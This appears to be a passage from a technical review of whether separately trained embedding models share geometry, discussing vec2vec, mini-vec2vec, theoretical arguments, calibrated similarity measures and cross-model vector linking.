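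The cycle-consistency loss is the squared error after translating a vector from A to B and back, $\mathbb{E}\,\|F_{B\to A}(F_{A\to B}(x)) - x\|^2$, with a matching term for B. It penalizes translators that send many different texts to the same vector, because the return translation cannot separate them. A translator that scrambles the texts consistently can still have a low loss, because the return translation can undo the scrambling.

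The last loss, called vector space preservation, penalizes changes in the dot products among a batch of $n$ vectors:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(x_i\cdot x_j - F_{A\to B}(x_i)\cdot F_{A\to B}(x_j)\big)^2,$$

and likewise from B to A. (The formula as Jha and colleagues print it compares dot products from two batches of unrelated texts, which would have no reason to agree, so the version here is the likely intention.) This excludes most scramblings, because swapping two texts usually changes their similarities to all the others. Only a rearrangement that leaves every similarity unchanged could satisfy all the losses and still be wrong. A square has such rearrangements, but a large, irregular cloud of embeddings should have none.

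This last loss builds the assumption of shared metric geometry into the training. If two models gave the same pairs of texts very different similarities, no translator could both match the texts correctly and preserve the similarities.

### What vec2vec achieved

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two disjoint sets of 1 million passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and Wikipedia text. They tested it on 65,536 texts in batches of 8,192. Five of their models were text embedding models with 768 dimensions. Across the 14 directions of translation between those built on different pretrained networks, top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 and mean rank from 1.02 to 2.88. Accuracy was at least 0.95 in ten directions, and the other four were all between GTR and either GTE or E5. Pairs built on the same pretrained network scored 0.99 or higher, but their raw vectors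 mostly match without translation.

They also tried one much larger model, a Qwen embedding model with 4 billion parameters and 2,560 dimensions. Top-1 accuracy among 1,024 candidates was 0.92 from GTE to Qwen and 0.88 from Qwen to GTE, so the method does not require models of similar size or with the same number of dimensions. But accuracy fell sharply on medical records and for CLIP, and the results come from the best of several training runs because many runs failed.

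The paper's introduction says that translations reach a cosine similarity of up to 0.96 with the true vectors, but the highest value in its tables and results section is 0.92, for translation from Stella to GTE. Both of those models are built on BERT, and comparing their untranslated vectors is enough to match every text correctly. Between models with different pretrained networks, the highest cosine is 0.87, for translation into GTE from Granite and from GTR. The optimal transport baseline reached 0.85 in both cases while matching almost no texts correctly.

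Translated vectors also kept some of the content of the texts. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails from the Enron corpus, generated text from the translated vectors with an existing inversion method, and used GPT-4o to judge whether that text leaked any information about the original email. For some model pairs, it found leaks for as many as 80% of the emails. This matters for privacy, but it is weak evidence of shared geometry, because a vector can be far from its target and still reveal the topic of an email.

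To find out which losses matter, they retrained the translator from GTE to GTR with parts removed:

| Version | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| Without similarity preservation | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,196.64 |
| Without cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941.36 |
| Without latent discriminators | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897.09 |
| Without similarity preservation and cycle consistency | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365.24 |
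| Without tuned hyperparameters | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,011.73 |

Every change reduced top-1 accuracy to about zero. The cosines suggest what went wrong. If a translator outputs realistic GTR vectors that have nothing to do with the texts, its expected cosine is $\mu\cdot\mu = \|\mu\|^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the unit-length target vectors. The transport baseline scored 0.70 into GTR from every text model with almost no correct matches, which suggests that $\|\mu\|$ is about 0.70 and $\|\mu\|^2$ about 0.49. Four of the five failed translators scored between 0.47 and 0.50. They had apparently learned what GTR vectors look like, but not which vector belongs to which text. (A translator that always outputs one typical GTR vector would score about the same.)

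The ablation is weak evidence that all of these losses are necessary, or that the similarity loss works because the two models share similarities. It covers only one direction between two models, and it does not test removing the reconstruction loss or the output discriminators. Untuned hyperparameters alone were enough to make training fail, so removing a loss may have hurt the results only because the hyperparameters needed retuning. Removing two losses together also gave a better mean rank than removing either one alone, which would be odd if each contributed separately.

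vec2vec needs a fair amount of data. With 1 million GTR embeddings and only 10,000 GTE embeddings, the translator from GTE to GTR had a top-1 accuracy of 0.01. With 50,000 GTE embeddings, accuracy was 0.81, and with 500,000 it reached 0.92, the same as with a million. At 10,000 the mean rank was 1,462, much better than the 4,096 expected from guessing, so the translator had found some of the large-scale arrangement without being able to pick out individual texts.

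### mini-vec2vec and the case for a rotation

The similarity loss discourages vec2vec's neural network from reshaping the space but does not prevent it. Dar therefore asked whether a linear map, kept close to a rotation, could also translate the embeddings. His method, mini-vec2vec, has no adversarial training.

He first subtracts the mean from each cloud and scales every vector to length 1. He then matches cluster centres as outlined earlier, with 20 clusters in each cloud. If $S^A$ and $S^B$ are the tables of cosine similarities among the centres, the best matching is the permutation $\pi$ that maximizes

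$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

This is a quadratic assignment problem. With 20 centres, there are about $2.4\times 10^{18}$ possible matchings, and each table has only 190 similarities for choosing between them. An approximate solver starts from 30 random points and keeps the best result. Because clustering and matching are both unreliable, Dar repeats the whole step 30 times and uses all the results together.

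The matched centres then serve as anchors for relative representations. The method pairs each vector from A with the average of the 50 vectors from B whose similarities to the anchors are closest to its own. It uses these averages because the two datasets contain different texts, so the vectors have no true partners. A Procrustes fit to the artificial pairs gives a first rotation.

The first rotation is rough, with a mean cosine between 0.22 and 0.44 depending on the models. To improve it, Dar translates a sample of 10,000 vectors, averages the 50 vectors from B nearest to each translation, fits a new rotation from the sampled vectors to these averages, and takes the mean of the old and new matrices. He repeats this many times. He then groups A's vectors into 500 clusters and uses their translated centres as the starting point for clustering B's vectors. Finally, he matches the two sets of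 centres with another Procrustes fit and averages the result with the previous map. Averaging rotations shrinks the directions on which they disagree, so the final map is only approximately orthogonal.

Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions among the same five text models, and the mean rank was at most 1.10. Dar compared these scores with the published results of vec2vec, which also used 8,192 candidates. The largest improvements were between GTR and E5. From E5 to GTR, for example, accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for vec2vec. From Stella to GTR, accuracy was slightly lower than vec2vec's, at 0.96 compared with 1.00. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and used about 26,000 embeddings from each model, while vec2vec usually took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. Results hardly varied over three runs, although the pair of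 GTR and GTE needed 30 clusters instead of 20 and occasionally still reached an accuracy of only about 0.9.

The success of a rotation is stronger evidence of shared geometry than the success of a neural network, which could have created the right distances during translation. A rotation can't change distances, so if the translated vectors are nearest to the right targets, the source space must already have had roughly the right distances. The success of the matching step is also evidence of shared geometry.

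mini-vec2vec also puts the failure of optimal transport in a different light. For models with different pretrained networks, the best transport method was one that compares the pairwise distances in the two spaces, so its failure alone might have suggested that the distances disagree. Dar thinks that a small number of stable landmarks makes the search easier, and that transport methods might work too if they started from cluster centres.

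The agreement is still far from exact. If two spaces had identical metric geometry, some rotation would give a cosine of 1. After refinement, the mean cosine between translated and true vectors, measured with the means removed, was between 0.49 and 0.71, which corresponds to angles of roughly 61 and 45 degrees. Retrieval can work at such angles because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15, so a cosine of 0.5 stands out. But a translation with a cosine of 0.5, even when rescaled to fit best, accounts for only a quarter of its target's squared length. A fit to true pairs might come closer than Dar's unpaired fit did, but different starting points led to nearly the same cosine, so an unlucky starting point doesn't explain the gap. These embedding models seem to share enough of their geometry to identify a text, but to differ in much of the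 rest.

### What theory predicts

Whether separately trained models should share a metric geometry depends on how many different geometries achieve the lowest possible training loss. If only one does, the embeddings of any two models that reach that loss will match up to a rotation.

Huh and colleagues describe an idealized case in which there is only one. Their world consists of discrete events, and a modality such as images or text records each event as exactly one observation, with a different observation for every event. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to separate pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. If the world is smooth enough, a perfectly trained learner $f$ satisfies

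$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c.$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. Observations correspond one to one to events, so this quantity is the same for two images as for the two sentences that describe the same events. The dot products in the two models then differ at most by a constant, and the constant cancels in the squared distance,

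$$\|f(x_a)-f(x_b)\|^2 = f(x_a)\cdot f(x_a) + f(x_b)\cdot f(x_b) - 2f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b).$$

The image model and the text model would therefore have exactly the same metric geometry. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for observations that lose information, as nearly all captions do.

Language models learn to predict the next token, and this allows more than one geometry. A model computes the probability of a token $v$ after a context $c$ from its last hidden state $h(c)$ and a vector $w_v$ for the token:

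$$p(v\mid c) \propto \exp\big(h(c)\cdot w_v\big).$$

Suppose that a second model, with hidden states $h'(c)$ and token vectors $w'_v$, gives every token the same probability in every context. Comparing each token with a fixed token $v_0$ removes the normalizing constant, which gives

$$h(c)\cdot(w_v - w_{v_0}) = h'(c)\cdot(w'_v - w'_{v_0}).$$

For as many tokens as the hidden states have dimensions, we can write the differences between token vectors as the rows of two square matrices, $W$ for the first model and $W'$ for the second. Then $Wh(c) = W'h'(c)$ for every context. If both matrices are invertible, $h'(c) = (W')^{-1}W\,h(c)$, so a single linear map translates all hidden states of the first model into those of the second. Invertible matrices exist only if the tokens are varied enough, which researchers call a diversity condition. *All or None* (2024) credits the general result to earlier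 work and states its two requirements, diversity and equal dimension.

The theorem guarantees only a linear map, which need not be a rotation. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state and halving the first coordinate of every token vector changes the distances between hidden states but leaves all the dot products $h(c)\cdot w_v$, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. So two language models with identical predictions could have different metric geometries. Other features of training, such as penalties on large weights, might make some of these geometries more likely than others, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also applies only to the last hidden state and assumes identical predictions, whereas real language models make different predictions and often have different vocabularies.

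*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) studies an objective that determines the geometry of the embeddings up to a rotation. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that should have similar embeddings. An additional term prevents the model from giving every input the same embedding.

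Their main theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where each modality represents different states with different inputs. It also assumes that positive pairs connect the same states equally often in every modality. Replacing images with captions then only relabels the inputs, without changing the loss. So if the best solution is unique up to a rotation, a JEPA that reaches it on images and another that reaches it on captions must learn the same embedding, up to a rotation.

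They prove uniqueness for a loss based on squared distance, with embeddings whose $k$ coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. For a positive pair of states $z$ and $z'$ with embeddings $h(z)$ and $h(z')$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z)-h(z')\|^2 = 2k - 2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[h_j(z)\,h_j(z')\big].$$

Training therefore selects the $k$ coordinates that agree most across positive pairs. These are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records which states the pairs connect, and they are unique up to a rotation if the $k$-th eigenvalue is larger than the next. The variance constraint rules out the stretching that next-token prediction allows, because stretching would make the variance unequal across directions. If two modalities have somewhat different positive pairs, a further theorem bounds the resulting mismatch.

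The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real modalities lose information, that they have not proved uniqueness for the loss used in their own experiments, and that no experiment meets all the conditions of the main theorem. Another theoretical paper from the same month, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), examines how a single multilingual model represents translations of the same sentence. According to Balestriero and LeCun's summary, these representations align because languages share a hierarchical structure beneath their surface features.

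The theory predicts that the choice of positive pairs matters more than scale. Two captions of one photograph share little except the scene, while two masked copies of one caption also share its wording, which no image model can match. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany 940 million web images, and compared them with a vision model, DINOv2, on the benchmark of Huh and colleagues. The encoder trained on different texts about the same image had a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.184, compared with 0.111 for next-token prediction on the same texts and 0.088 for masked copies of one text. The best large language model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is less controlled because an image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the encoders' training data already contained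 information from the images.

In a more direct test of the rotation, they trained a decoder to turn caption embeddings back into text, then fitted maps from image embeddings to caption embeddings on 30,000 captioned Flickr images. On new Flickr images, an unconstrained linear map did slightly better than a rotation, scoring 0.531 against 0.504 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. On images from another dataset, COCO, the rotation scored 0.802, the linear map 0.635 and a small neural network 0.585. The more flexible maps had apparently fitted peculiarities of the Flickr data, while the rotation captured a relation that also held on COCO. Yet even after rotation, the mean cosine between the embeddings of an image and its caption was only about 0.3. In smaller encoders trained on Flickr alone, the correlation between the rotated spaces was 0.70 along the main direction of the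 text space and fell to about 0.1 by the sixtieth direction.

They also tried to align text encoders with DINOv2 without any pairs, using a method that matches clusters and refines an orthogonal map, much as Dar's does. The score was the share of candidates closer than the true match, which is 0 for perfect alignment and 0.5 for chance. The encoder that learned from different texts about the same image scored 0.018. The next-token encoder of the same size averaged 0.287 and failed in half of its runs, but Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, also a next-token model, matched the score of 0.018. So next-token prediction can produce a geometry that an unpaired method can align, but it seems to need much more scale. The models that Jha and colleagues and Dar translated so well include E5 and GTE, which learned through contrastive training on pairs of related texts. That training is closer to learning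 from different texts about the same image than to next-token prediction, so the translation results may overstate how much geometry the hidden states of ordinary language models share.

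## The view that models share neighbours but not distances

A rotation can translate perfectly between two models' embeddings only if the models share the same distances between items, but Huh and colleagues mostly measured whether models share neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that models increasingly share neighbours, and that much of the evidence for any further similarity comes from flawed measurements. Their Aristotelian representation hypothesis states that networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. Two such networks would place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

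Models that share distances also share neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one but not the reverse. Evidence of shared neighbours is therefore compatible with both, and the dispute is over whether models also share distances.

### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two spaces without fitting a translator. Take $n$ texts, subtract each model's mean vector, and tabulate the dot products among the centred vectors:

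$$K_{ij} = (x_i-\bar x)\cdot(x_j-\bar x), \qquad K'_{ij} = (y_i-\bar y)\cdot(y_j-\bar y).$$

Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}'^2}}.$$

In its linear form, centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' tables of dot products between centred embeddings. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, in which case a rotation and a single scale factor map one model's centred embeddings onto the other's. CKA therefore measures metric geometry, apart from overall scale. Other versions replace the dot product with a different similarity between vectors.

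The other measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues used. If $N(i)$ and $N'(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $i$ in the two spaces, then

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N(i)\cap N'(i)|}{k}.$$

For the four-point spaces A and C from earlier, whose distances differ, linear CKA is 0.86 and the neighbour score with $k=2$ is 0.75. Averaged over all 24 ways of pairing the points, CKA is still 0.57 and the neighbour score is still 0.67, so most of each score comes from having so few points.

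### How width and depth inflate similarity

Shuffling the texts of one model destroys any relation between the two tables, but CKA does not fall to zero. The diagonal entries of each table are squared lengths, which are never negative, and after any shuffle they still meet the diagonal entries of the other table. The exact average over all shuffles is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D\,D'}}{n-1}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad D = \frac{\big(\sum_i K_{ii}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}$$

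and $D'$ is the same quantity for the second model. $D$ counts the effective dimensions of a cloud of vectors. It equals $d$ if the vectors vary equally in $d$ directions and less if a few directions dominate. The chance level of CKA is therefore of order $d/n$, as Gröger and colleagues show by another route, and it rises with the width of the models.

For the neighbour score, by contrast, the value expected after shuffling doesn't depend on the models' width. Each of a text's $k$ neighbours in one space has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the other, and the researcher chooses $k$.

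Suppose that two unrelated models each place 1,024 texts at random, with equal variance in all directions. For such samples, the chance level of CKA comes to about $d/(n+d)$. With $k=10$, the expected scores are:

| Measure | Two models of width 768 | Two models of width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Neighbour score | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

A researcher who compared these CKA values might conclude that larger models are converging, even though the models are unrelated. Real vectors have lower chance levels because they vary much more in some directions than in others, but the same bias affects them, including when the models do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple random model that, with a fixed number of texts, the measured CKA of two partly related clouds approaches 1 as their width grows, whatever their true agreement.

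A second bias grows with model depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so many studies, including that of Huh and colleagues, compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. With $M$ pairs of layers, the expected best score under chance can exceed the mean chance score by an amount of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much chance scores vary. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 pairs (two 12-layer models) would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 pairs (two 32-layer models) about 3.2. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the actual inflation is smaller.

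Choosing the best-scoring layer pair hardly inflates neighbour scores. With 1,024 texts and $k=10$, the standard deviation under chance is about 0.001 if we treat the texts as independent, so the best of 1,024 layer pairs would score only about 0.013 by chance.

Width does not bias translation scores on held-out texts, because the chance level of retrieval depends only on the number of candidates. It therefore cannot explain the results of vec2vec and mini-vec2vec, though picking the best layer or training run can still inflate them.

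### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with a shuffled control. They scramble the pairing of items between 200 and 500 times, recompute the score each time, and take as a threshold $\tau$ the value that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

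After calibration, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.15. If a study reports the best pair of layers, it must apply each shuffle identically to all layers of a model and record the best pair again. In simulations with unrelated layers, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best still inflated the scores.

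They then repeated the comparison of Huh and colleagues on the same 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's rank in performance:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
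| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Similarity after a Procrustes fit | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes row covers only the 48 pairs with DINOv2 vision models, because shuffling takes a lot of computation for that measure.) Better language models share more neighbours with vision models, and this trend remains after calibration. The trend in global measures weakens a great deal, though how much remains depends on the measure. Tests with video encoders instead of image models showed the same contrast.

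Calibration removes most of the evidence that language and vision models share more global geometry as they improve. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA, so the models do share some global geometry.

To test whether models agree on local distances, Gröger and colleagues replaced the dot product in CKA with the similarity $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to zero unless two vectors are within a few bandwidths $\sigma$ of each other. With $\sigma=0.1$, the calibrated score fell to about zero, and for most pairs of models it was indistinguishable from chance. They conclude that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

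That test seems too insensitive to distance to support the conclusion. At $\sigma=0.1$, two vectors at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of about 0.000004. Each table then has ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, which explains why the uncalibrated scores were near 1 for all models. Because such a table contains very little information about distances, the comparison could fail even if the distances agreed. At $\sigma=0.5$, the comparison found agreement above chance.

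The Procrustes row is the most direct evidence about a rotation translator, because that measure is based on the error left by the best rotation. Judging by that row, a rotation from captions to images would do better than a shuffled control, but its error would shrink little as the models improve. Retrieval might still improve, since it depends more on neighbours. This prediction applies only to translation between text and images, because no comparison in the study pairs two language models.

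### Agreement across the whole space

CKA compares similarity values across all pairs of items, while the neighbour score uses only close pairs and compares which items are neighbours, not how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. It examines whether models also agree on relations that span the whole space, and whether their agreement on neighbours extends to how far away those neighbours are.

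For the first question they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all items with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to go through all pairs from the closest to the farthest and add a link whenever its two ends are not yet connected. If the items form two distant clusters, each item's ten nearest neighbours may all lie in its own cluster, but the tree must contain a link between the clusters. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees:

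$$S_{\text{tree}} = \frac{|T\cap T'|}{n-1}.$$

Shuffled pairs would share about two links, a score of $2/n$.

They used the same 1,024 images and captions and the same numbers of language and vision models, and calibrated the scores in the same way. Tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and tended to rise with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the pairs was 0.968. They conclude that convergence in relational structure is not merely local.

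However, the tree is a weak test of global agreement. Unless there are ties, it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Each such link can serve at most two items, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. Two models that agreed only on nearest neighbours would therefore have a high overlap, and a strong correlation between this overlap and the neighbour score partly reflects how the tree is constructed. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may join nearby items and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry. Counting only the shared links between distant clusters would test their claim more directly.

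To answer the second question, they keep the shared links and weight each by how well the two models agree on its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_{ij} - \log \tilde d'_{ij}|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tilde d_{ij}$ and $\tilde d'_{ij}$ are the distances in the two spaces, each divided by the 90th percentile of its model's distances, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the comparison is. If two distances differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau=1$, 39% at $\tau=0.1$, and less than 0.01% at $\tau=0.01$. The table gives the average calibrated score as a share of the score without distances, and the average rank correlation between the size of a language model and its score, calculated within families of models:

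| Agreement demanded | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Correlation with size, neighbours | Correlation with size, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identities only | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| $\tau=1$ | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| $\tau=0.001$ | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| $\tau=0.0001$ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

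The scores must fall as $\tau$ shrinks, because a smaller $\tau$ penalises any mismatch more heavily. The correlations depend only on how the models rank, so they need not fall, but they did. Their decline was statistically significant for neighbours and for the tree, whether the study varied the size of the language model or of the vision model. Larger models agree better on which items are neighbours, but this advantage fades when the score also requires similar distances.

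The weighted neighbour scores also roughly fit an average mismatch of a little under 20% in distance. Below $\tau=0.01$, each tenfold reduction in $\tau$ cuts the neighbour score by a factor of about eight, as we would expect if a few distances agreed very closely by coincidence. The rows with the smallest $\tau$ therefore add little, and most of the information about the trend is in the step from $\tau=1$ to $\tau=0.1$. It is hard to judge whether a mismatch of nearly 20% is large, because distances between neighbours in high-dimensional spaces often fall within a narrow range, and unrelated models might come almost as close.

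The same pattern appeared with cosine similarities instead of distances, with distances adjusted for the local shape of the cloud, and with 143 pairs of video and language models. Given these results, a rotation translator should place embeddings near the right neighbours but at the wrong distances, and its explained variance should improve less with scale than its retrieval does. Like the study it answers, this one only compares models across modalities, so some of the mismatch probably comes from what the captions leave out and not from the models.

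### A theory in which languages share a grammar

*A theory of platonic representations in language models*, by Doshi and colleagues, derives an explanation for why models would share neighbours even if their distances differ. The derivation assumes an artificial world in which two languages express the same content in different words.

A sentence in this world is the bottom row of a tree. The symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels, which produces the 16 symbols of the sentence. Each symbol has four possible expansions. The two languages share expansion rules at the upper levels, which represent meaning, but have different symbols and rules at the lower levels, which represent vocabulary and local syntax. To produce a sentence and its translation, the researchers generate one upper tree and complete it twice, once with each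 language's lower rules.

For such data, an algorithm called belief propagation computes the best possible prediction of the next token. It first works up from the visible tokens, inferring which symbols probably produced them, then which symbols produced those. After inferring the top of the tree, it works down the branch that leads to the next token. Doshi and colleagues assign each step to one layer of an idealized network, using three layers for the way up and four for the way down.

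This explains why similarity between translations peaks in the middle layers. The first layers encode beliefs about symbols near the surface, which differ between languages. The middle layers encode beliefs about the upper levels of the tree, which are the same for a sentence and its translation. The last layers return to language-specific symbols because they must predict a token. Similarity is imperfect even in the middle layers because they still carry some low-level beliefs that the network needs later to move back down the tree.

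Eight-layer transformers trained on the artificial sentences showed this profile on both the mutual nearest-neighbour score and information imbalance. Information imbalance measures how highly one space ranks the nearest neighbours from the other, and runs from 0 for perfect agreement to about 1 for unrelated spaces. OLMo-3-7B, a real language model, had a similar profile on English and Polish. In the artificial languages, similarity rose when the languages shared more levels of the grammar and when the models were trained on more data. It also appeared between two models trained separately, each on one language, so neighbour agreement doesn't require joint training, at least when the languages share enough structure.

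The theory also shows how neighbours can agree while distances don't. A middle-layer vector consists of beliefs about different levels placed side by side, so the squared distance between two sentences is a sum:

$$\|h_i - h_j\|^2 = S_{ij} + P_{ij}.$$

$S_{ij}$ comes from the shared upper levels and is roughly the same in both languages, while $P_{ij}$ comes from the surface levels and differs between the languages. If $S_{ij}$ varies more across sentence pairs than $P_{ij}$ does, the closest sentences will be largely the same in both languages, even though the distances differ.

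A rotation could carry the shared part from one space to the other but could not supply the second language's surface part. If the shared part made up half of every vector's squared length and the rest were unrelated, a translated vector would have a cosine of 0.5 with its target. Dar's rotations between text embedding models reached similar cosines, with nearly perfect retrieval. But those models embedded the same English texts, so the part they did not share must come from something other than a difference between languages.

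Two languages can also have the same neighbourhoods inside one model without sharing coordinates, because the model may encode the same meaning along different directions for each. Doshi and colleagues tested for shared coordinates with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a hidden symbol of the upper grammar from a model's vectors. They trained the probe on one language and applied it unchanged to the other. When none of the model's training sentences mixed the languages, the probe transferred poorly however much data the model was trained on, even though the neighbourhoods were similar.

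Training on sentences that mix the two languages changed this. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the phrases in each sentence are replaced with their counterparts in the other language, the number of examples that connect the languages is proportional to $\epsilon P$, where $P$ is the number of sentences. The theory predicts that coordinates become shared once $\epsilon P$ is large enough, so the required $P$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon$, and the trained models followed this prediction. The identity map would therefore work as a translator between two languages in one model only with enough mixed text, whereas a fitted rotation might work without any.

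If each layer adds something more abstract to what it inherits, then removing the inherited part should also make languages look more alike. Doshi and colleagues found this in two real models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, when they subtracted from each layer whatever a linear map could predict from the layer before. Across most layers, the remainder was more similar between English and Romanian, and between English and Polish, than the full hidden states were. A translator fitted to these remainders might therefore preserve meaning better than one fitted to the full states, although it would discard information that the model needs to predict words.

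### Text models whose short distances agree

Evidence from text embedding models counts against the view that models share neighbours but not distances. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies two databases that hold vectors from different embedding models and share some documents, with no record of which ones. Its method for finding the shared documents works only if the models agree, up to scale, on short distances.

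The first experiment compared Mistral's and OpenAI's embeddings of the same documents. It grouped pairs of documents by their distance in Mistral's space and correlated the two models' distances within each group. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the correlation exceeded 0.8 for distances up to about 0.57, then fell quickly to near zero for the longest distances. The short-range correlation was much weaker for models trained without contrastive learning.

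Contrastive training offers an explanation, at least when its positive pairs are two versions of the same text. Near a given text, a matrix $G$ describes how strongly the model stretches small changes of meaning in each direction. Chen and colleagues approximate the training loss near that text by

$$c\,\operatorname{tr}(G) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\det G,$$

where the first term penalizes stretching, which would separate the two versions, and the second rewards spreading different texts out. Setting the derivative to zero gives $cI = \frac{\lambda}{2}G^{-1}$, so $G = \frac{\lambda}{2c}I$. The best model stretches all directions equally. Two models that both reach this optimum, with their own values $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, therefore agree on short distances up to the factor $\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_2}$, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the distance.

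The result depends on the assumption that the two versions of a text differ by a small random step, equally likely in all directions, and that both models learn from steps of this kind. Real training pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it, hardly fit that description. If two developers choose different kinds of pairs, the theorem no longer guarantees agreement.

Even when short distances are similar in two models' embedding spaces, long distances may differ. Rolling up a sheet of paper barely changes the distance between nearby points but brings opposite edges together, and no rotation maps the flat sheet onto the rolled one. If embedding spaces differ in this way, a rotation should fit well within any one neighbourhood, but different neighbourhoods would need different rotations. This is somewhat like the word spaces described earlier, where the best linear map changed from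 one neighbourhood to the next.

A correlation near zero at long range doesn't prove that the spaces bend differently. Suppose the distances between unrelated texts are about 1.3 in both models and vary independently by about 0.03. The correlation is zero, but the two models' distances for the same pair usually differ by only about 3%. A rotation could easily align the spaces despite differences that small. Dar's success with matching cluster centres also suggests that text embedding models share some long-range structure, perhaps because averaging over a cluster removes much of the variation between single texts.

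The linking method starts from a few known pairs, called seeds, and describes each vector by its distances to them, much as relative representations do. It gives distant seeds less weight, proposes pairs of vectors whose descriptions match, and repeats this with many different subsets of the known pairs. Pairs that many subsets support then become known pairs for the next round. Chen and colleagues tested it with 15 seeds and databases that had 30% of their combined documents in common. The table compares it with a Procrustes fit on the same seeds, using F1, a score that combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found:

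| Models | Documents | Linking method | Procrustes fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and OpenAI | NFCorpus | 88.3% | 19.3% |
| GTE and OpenAI | SciFact | 86.0% | 9.9% |
| GTE and Mistral | ArguAna | 80.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral and OpenAI | SciDocs | 82.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen and KaLM | FiQA | 79.8% | 2.4% |

On FEVER, a collection of 5.4 million documents, the method found 69% of the true links with 30 seeds, and 94% of the links it proposed were right.

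Such results would be hard to explain if text embedding models shared only the identities of their neighbours, because the method compares patterns of distances. The results don't directly contradict the cross-modal studies, which compared captions with images and used language models trained on next-token prediction. But they suggest that the Aristotelian hypothesis understates what contrastively trained text models have in common. Short distances alone may not explain the success either, because the method chooses seeds that lie far apart, and these cannot all be close to one document. Choosing seeds at random instead reduced the share of true links found in one test from 82% to 16% on average, with large differences between runs. However, the method's weighting limits the influence of distant seeds.

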